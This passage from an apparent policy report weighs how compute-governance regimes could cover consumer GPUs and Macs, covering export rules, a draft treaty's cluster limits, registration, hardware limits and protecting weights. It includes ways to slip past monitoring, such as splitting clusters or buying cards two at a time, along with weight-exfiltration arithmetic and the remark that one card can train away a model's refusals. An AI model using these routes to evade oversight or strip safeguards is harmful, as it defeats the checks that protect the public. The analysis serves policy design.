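| $0.09, the rack's best case | $4.40, Mac in constant use | 98% |
| $4.00, Moonshot's price | $4.40, Mac in constant use | 9% |
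| $4.00, Moonshot's price | $106, Mac in use one hour a day | 96% |

The rack's technical advantage is large enough to absorb the slowdown from almost any check, but customers pay a company's price rather than the rack's best-case cost. At Moonshot's price, a 20% loss of throughput would raise the cost to $5.00 and make a constantly busy Mac cheaper. Few people keep a desktop that busy, so most would still save money by staying with the data center. Heavy users, people who value privacy highly and people who already own suitable hardware would be likely to leave.

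For an owner who bought a graphics card to play games, u is little more than the price of electricity. An RTX 5090 that draws 575 watts and generates 48 tokens per second uses about 3.3 kWh per million tokens, which costs about $0.40 at $0.12 per kWh. That is a tenth of Moonshot's price, though for a much smaller model. If the small model is good enough, this owner has a financial reason to leave even if the checks cost nothing.

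Businesses that run small models may have little reason to use the classic data-center chips either. Akamai, a cloud company, tested a server version of the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card on a 49-billion-parameter model and measured up to 1.63 times the throughput of an H100. Akamai sells access to these cards, so it has an interest in a good result. The workstation version costs less than half the H100's launch price. If a regime monitored H100s but not RTX PRO 6000s, a business with a model of this size could avoid monitoring and save money.

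Some proposed controls would reduce throughput by far more than 20%. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits on communication bandwidth or latency. If such a limit applied to the links inside a rack, it would remove much of what makes the rack efficient for large mixture-of-experts models. The fallback, cutting power to a facility, is more drastic still because its lawful customers would have to go elsewhere at once. Koopmanschap and Barten expect reliable checks to let permitted work continue and make governments more willing to adopt a regime.

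Checks that don't slow inference keep k close to zero. Bit-exact verification is the clearest candidate, because the running system has to do little more than record each batch size. Lawful users then have no reason to leave over speed, and every improvement in data-center chips can lower the prices they pay. Some would still object to inspectors sampling their requests, even in a sealed environment, so b wouldn't fall to zero. Fast checks also wouldn't attract people who intend to break the rule, because they would risk discovery on monitored chips at any price.

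Prices could also drive users away, even without any checks. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the supply from data-center chips grows 3.4-fold. It therefore expects the price of large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are the most likely to fit on home hardware. If Moonshot raised its price from $4.00 to $4.50, the busy Mac Studio would be cheaper.

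## Whether consumer hardware can be brought under the rules

Regulators worried about users leaving monitored chips could try to extend the rules to gaming cards and desktops. US export controls already cover some of this hardware, limiting which chips companies can ship to countries such as China. These controls can't verify inference because they don't restrict what owners in the United States do with their cards. But they show how difficult it is to write a rule that covers AI hardware without also covering ordinary computers.

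### How export law treats gaming cards

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets the controls. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is arithmetic speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote 3A090, the main category for AI chips. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, exporters then needed permission for certain consumer graphics cards too.

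Under the 2023 rule, a chip not meant for data centers falls into the category if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The RTX 5090 qualifies, with a TPP of about 6,700 based on NVIDIA's rated speeds. Most gaming cards are below the threshold.

An exporter can still send an RTX 5090 to China without a full license under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). According to the November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, the exception covers a category of chips "except for items designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" that also exceed the category's upper limit. It therefore excludes the H100 but can cover a gaming card.

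The exporter has to notify BIS, which can refuse. According to the bureau's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, the notice must give the chip's TPP and its performance density (performance relative to size). It must also include a data sheet or similar document showing whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centers or for consumers. Each notice can name only one final recipient and one user.

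The distinction mostly exempts ordinary gamers from the controls, but it depends partly on how a company advertises its product. The difference between products on either side can be small. For example, NVIDIA sells the RTX PRO 6000 both as a workstation card and in a server version.

### The bills before Congress in late 2026

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package. Two of the bills concern the chips themselves, and the third restricts sales of chipmaking equipment.

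The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that a House committee approved in January would set two performance thresholds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Exporters would need a license above the lower threshold and could not sell to countries of concern above the higher one. Eastland reports that the bill aims to block NVIDIA Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the text lawmakers circulated in November would permanently ban the most advanced chips.

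The bill's sponsor, Brian Mast, told the committee that he would have no business restricting these sales if the chips only ran video games. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, is also a Blackwell chip. A threshold based only on performance could cover it, but one that keeps the wording about data centers would probably leave it out.

The Chip Security Act raises the same problem. It would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for tracking their location or checking inventory. If the final law defines these chips by category 3A090, exporters would have to add that mechanism to the most powerful gaming cards too.

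Regulators still focus mainly on data centers. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips through data centers in other countries. The rule doesn't cover models that people run on their own graphics cards.

### What a stockpile of gaming cards could do

The most detailed study of gaming cards and export controls is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It predates 2025 and considers how many high-end cards Chinese actors could stockpile by 2035, mainly for training.

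| Scenario | How the stockpiler gets cards | IAPS's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept modest to avoid provoking stricter controls | Likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly work and policy on gaming cards doesn't change much |
| Massive investment | Very large legal imports with broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would probably react |
| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, plus smuggling | Better policy could cut the total to about a third |

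IAPS estimates that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or millions of gaming cards within ten years. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips and offered about three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. But the study expected data-center chips to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. The stockpile could replicate GPT-4 quickly but would not be enough to keep up with the frontier. It would also provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, so its importance depends on how well China's chip industry does.

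The price advantage has since shrunk. At the August 2026 median of $4,700, an RTX 5090 costs about a seventh of the H100's launch price. It has about 42% of the H100's TPP, so it still offers roughly three times as much rated performance per dollar, which is at the bottom of IAPS's range.

The threefold speed gap applies to training, while the gap for inference depends on the model's size. A model that fits on one gaming card needs no communication between cards, so the data-center chip's lead may be small. A trillion-parameter model doesn't fit on one card, and a data-center rack runs it far more than three times as fast as gaming cards do.

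A government that ran one agent on each of 100,000 RTX 5090s, using a 32-billion-parameter model at 48 tokens per second, would generate 4.8 million tokens per second in total. Twelve GB200 racks could match that in the best case while running a much larger model. A government would therefore have little reason to choose gaming cards for inference unless it couldn't get data-center chips. The cards' one advantage would be that their owner could spread them over any number of buildings.

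For private use, the size of the stockpile hardly matters, because one card is enough. IAPS's recommendations are also about exports, and include closer checks on buyers, no license exceptions for blacklisted companies, and no warranty or technical support for cards that turn up in data centers. These measures might stop bulk purchases but wouldn't affect someone who buys a card in a shop and runs a model at home.

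### Exempting consumer cards

The simplest option is to leave consumer cards out of the rules. Aarne and Petrie think an international agreement could probably do this, as long as governments make reasonable efforts to stop anyone from collecting large numbers of them.

They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice a state or large company that uses gaming cards on a large scale. Distributors could also be required to show that the buyers of a random sample of cards were ordinary consumers. The larger one buyer's share of the market, the more obvious the purchases become.

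Aarne and Petrie accept that small malicious users would escape. They doubt that restrictions on new cards would help much, because governments couldn't practically recall the cards people already own. Police and intelligence agencies would have to deal with such users in any case, so the restrictions would burden everyone else for little benefit.

Exempting consumer hardware costs little and preserves privacy, but the argument for it relies on developers keeping powerful weights secret. Aarne and Petrie assume that their proposed security processors would protect frontier models, so people with gaming cards would have nothing very dangerous to run. That protection doesn't cover open-weight models, which reach gaming cards about a year after similar capabilities appear at the frontier.

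One partial answer is that organizations with more computing power should stay ahead and can use their better models to develop countermeasures. An agreement may therefore need to govern only the most capable models at any given time, rather than every model above a fixed level of capability. This is reasonable for software defenses that people install, but less reassuring for a capability that remains dangerous however good the newest models are.

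An exemption for consumer hardware therefore suits a rule about frontier development or mass deployment, but is poorly suited to a ban on a particular open-weight model, because it would exempt some of the easiest ways to run that model.

### Counting clusters by total power

A regulator could instead count how much computing power is in one place, regardless of the type of chip. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, would require monitoring for any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of arithmetic speed or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

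The draft counts chips as a cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together over a network. The table shows how many devices it would take to cross the threshold, using August 2026 prices for the RTX 5090 and the other prices given earlier. An RTX 5090 counts as about 0.42 H100-equivalents.

| Device | Number that crosses the line | Limit it crosses first | Approximate price |
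|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 38 | Arithmetic | $179,000 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 14 | Memory | $186,000 |
| Mac Studio with 512 GB | 3 | Memory, if shared memory counts | $67,000 |

Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025 and wanted a limit that ordinary people wouldn't cross by accident. Hardly anyone has 38 gaming cards at home, so the limit mostly succeeds. Mac Studios may be an exception. If the treaty counts their shared memory, an enthusiast who connects four of them to run Kimi K3 would have to keep them in a declared facility and accept monitoring, even though the machines are too slow to serve many people.

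This limit is meant to constrain training. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the point at which monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, above which the draft bans training. A lower limit would be safer, but Scher and colleagues already call the 16-chip limit challenging to enforce, and they expect it to become quite difficult to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

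The same limit leaves room for a lot of inference. Six GB200 chips stay below it and, with 1,116 GB of memory, can hold Kimi K2.6. If each chip matched its best-case throughput in a full rack, the six would generate about 33,000 tokens per second, enough for about 950 agents at 35 tokens per second each. Thirty-two such sites could run about 30,000 agents. The draft forbids owners from splitting up clusters to avoid monitoring, but to enforce this, inspectors would first have to discover that the sites belong together.

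Scher and colleagues accept this gap because they want to stop new training while letting people use existing models. They acknowledge that if someone had already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference, an agreement would need more invasive controls.

They also want to restrict AI research, partly to keep consumer hardware outside the agreement. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given capability to a third each year. One RTX 5090 has about 1/38 of the power of the treaty's largest unmonitored cluster. At that rate, a single card could do the work of today's 16 H100s after about 3.3 years:

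3<sup>3.3</sup> ≈ 38

Monitoring only data centers would then no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say it would be morally undesirable to try.

### Deciding what counts as an AI chip

A limit on total power still needs a definition of the chips that count toward it. The draft includes graphics processors and any other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose for AI, but it leaves the precise definition to an annex. A technical body would propose changes, which the leading member states could veto.

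An online critic objected to comparing H100s with ordinary processors instead of gaming cards, and one of the treaty text's drafters defended the choice. The drafter estimated that the best consumer cards are probably within a factor of ten of an H100, and expected the treaty to control the desktop cards that NVIDIA markets for AI. The drafter thought banning top consumer cards would be tolerable, but banning laptops would be extremely costly or impossible. The technical body would therefore have to set the limit somewhere between the two.

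The estimate is conservative for today's cards. An H100 has only about 2.4 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an RTX 5090 and 2.5 times the memory. This leaves little room for a threshold that covers every useful data-center chip but no gaming cards.

Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic about technical definitions. They note that after BIS revised category 3A090 in 2023, Chinese buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling, which suggests the definition covered the right chips. But the H20 stayed within the revised limits and was still better than the H100 at some inference tasks, so the definition worked less well for inference than for training. IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction based on design and marketing for now, because manufacturers can design chips to get around technical limits and nobody had proposed a good enough alternative.

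### Registering or licensing cards

Registration could cover smaller quantities. Shops would record who buys each powerful card, as some governments require for other sensitive goods. A stricter version would require buyers to hold a license. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, two of which include licenses for AI developers or users, but they don't examine how such licenses would work for consumer cards.

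The draft treaty would only have governments make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which means three or more RTX 5090s. A buyer could stay below that threshold and still collect 38 cards by buying two at a time, 19 times. A register of individual cards would reveal the pattern if all 19 purchases were under one name, but not if 19 friends each bought two.

Registration would therefore be most useful against careless or very large buyers. It could also help police find out who owns suitable hardware. Rewards for informants might help identify buyers who use false names. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines from export violations they report, though the bill concerns smuggling, not domestic purchases.

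A register's larger weakness for checks on inference is that it can show who owns a card but not what the card does. Millions of people buy graphics cards for games, video editing or design, and their purchases look the same as those of someone who wants to run a banned model. The register would also miss cards that people already own and probably many second-hand sales. A regulator would collect personal information about all the lawful buyers while getting only weak evidence about the few who break the rule.

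Aarne and Petrie recommend a low registration threshold for data-center chips because a few companies own most of them and already keep export records, but neither reason applies to chips owned by households.

### Building limits into the cards

A manufacturer could also design gaming cards to be less useful for AI. This would cover every new card of that design without requiring inspectors to find each owner. IAPS says NVIDIA has already limited the AI performance of some consumer cards because it would prefer businesses to buy its more expensive data-center chips.

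Cryptocurrency mining offers a precedent. In 2021, NVIDIA sold gaming cards that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, but by 2022 mining software had restored the full speed.

A limit on AI would be harder to design than one on cryptocurrency mining, because mining repeats one known calculation, while AI models use the same kinds of arithmetic as many other programs, including software that improves game graphics. The manufacturer would have to choose a feature to limit that matters much more for AI than for games.

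- **Arithmetic speed.** A cap would slow training and prompt reading. Decode for one user would hardly change, because memory bandwidth limits it.
- **Memory bandwidth.** A cap would slow decode directly, but it would slow many games as well.
- **Memory size.** A cap would reduce the size of model that fits on the card. But users could offload part of a larger model to system memory, and IAPS cites reports that Chinese workshops already replace the memory chips on gaming cards.
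- **Links between cards.** A limit would make large clusters less useful, but it wouldn't affect a model that fits on one card.

Manufacturers could instead add to consumer hardware the security mechanisms that researchers have proposed for data-center chips. CNAS describes three. A location check would show whether an exported chip has entered a forbidden country. A limit on fast communication between chips would keep users from connecting too many for training. Offline licensing would let a chip do only a set amount of work before its owner needed a new license.

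Only the last of these could restrict a single card at home, and it would restrict games along with AI unless the card could distinguish between them. It would also let the license issuer switch off people's computers. CNAS warns against repeating the Clipper chip, a US government device whose built-in access for officials created serious privacy and security problems.

Manufacturers can enforce some limits on consumer devices. iPhones block unauthorized apps, and game consoles make it difficult to run arbitrary software. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on cards that can run any software or have fast networking, so that most buyers choose more restricted ones. People who need a general-purpose card could still buy one legally, but a determined violator could also pay the tax.

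Strong enforcement is difficult because owners have physical access to their hardware. CNAS notes that commercial security features usually aren't designed to resist a well-funded attacker who has the device. A home user may lack such resources, but one skilled attacker could publish a method that thousands of others use. Even an unbreakable limit would apply only to new cards, so its effect would grow slowly as old cards wore out.

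### Keeping weights secret

Nobody can run a closed model on a gaming card without the model's weights. Protecting those weights therefore does more to prevent private use of frontier models than most restrictions on cards could.

One way to protect weights is to limit how much data can leave a data center, since weights are much larger than the text a model writes. Suppose a closed model's weights take up 900 GB, the size estimated earlier for GPT-4 at 4 bits. A thief with a connection of 1 gigabit per second could copy them in two hours. But a rack that writes 400,000 tokens per second needs to send only about 1.6 MB of text per second. If the operator capped outgoing traffic at that rate, copying the weights would take six and a half days, even if the thief used all of the allowed traffic. A thief who used only 1% of it to avoid attention would need almost two years.

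The cap wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so the operator would still need guards, limits on staff access and encryption. The protection also has to hold everywhere the developer keeps a copy because, as Aarne and Petrie warn, one compromised device may be enough.

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended export controls to the weights of some advanced AI models. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some developed abroad on chips made with US technology, according to *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

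That rule could have stopped a company from knowingly sending its weights to a forbidden country. It didn't cover open-weight models, and a license requirement doesn't physically prevent theft. The rule would have helped verification mainly by giving developers a legal reason to track who could access the weights.

### Deciding which weights to release

The last effective chance to control an open-weight model comes before publication, when the developer could test it for a restricted capability and withhold the weights if it has one. The tests would need to account for the tools, extra computing and further training that people who download the model can add.

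Limiting further training of existing models would help only with large training runs. The draft treaty would ban such training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take 73 days to do that much training at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, and a single RTX 5090 would take over seven years. But removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests can take far less training, which one card could easily do. Scher and colleagues concede that it isn't feasible to stop people from using weights that developers have already released.

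Releasing weights has substantial benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, which is one reason for work like the Finnish study of clinical records. Users can keep a version that works for them, even if its developer raises prices or shuts down a service. Open models also compete with the few companies that control frontier models, and limit the power those companies or a government could gain by deciding who may use AI.

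Researchers need open models too. Access to the weights let Karvonen and colleagues test DiFR and let Cankaya test exact reproduction. Independent experts can also examine an open model for faults without the developer's permission. A broad ban on publishing weights would make some verification research much harder.

Releasing the weights of most models brings these benefits. The strongest objection concerns the few models that add a serious new danger, because a release can't be undone, while the operator of a closed service can correct a mistake by blocking a user or adding a safeguard. This favors deciding whether to release each model based on its tested capabilities, rather than setting a general rule for or against open weights.

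A temporary delay may be enough when defenders can use the time to reduce the danger, as with Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3. It is less useful when they can't reduce the danger soon. Any restriction also has to bind every developer that could build such a model.

### Safeguards at the point of harm

A regulator can also put controls at the points where a model's answer could cause damage. These controls work the same way whether the answer came from a monitored data-center rack or a gaming card.

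In biology, someone with dangerous instructions still needs materials and equipment, which Hong and colleagues supplied in their trial. Companies that make synthetic DNA can make the materials harder to get by checking orders for dangerous sequences and verifying their customers. The burden falls mainly on suppliers and legitimate laboratories, and a supplier that doesn't screen its orders weakens the protection everywhere.

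To defend against hacking, software companies can shorten the time between publishing a security fix and installing it on users' machines, which leaves attackers less time to exploit the flaw that the fix reveals. This does little for old equipment that nobody updates, including some of the systems that are hardest to replace.

Mass messaging could be restricted at a different point, when the messages are sent. A person can generate thousands of messages at home but has to send them through email services, telephone networks or social media. The companies that run these services can limit new accounts and the number of messages each account sends. They would need to avoid blocking lawful political speech, and they couldn't stop every small campaign.

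Scher and colleagues support better defenses but doubt that these can be enough. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favor attackers. In other areas, defenders may eventually win but suffer serious harm before they are ready. If a model small enough for a home computer can pose such a danger, controls at the point of harm would reduce the risk but not remove it. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to stop the training of dangerous models before anyone has weights to release or steal.
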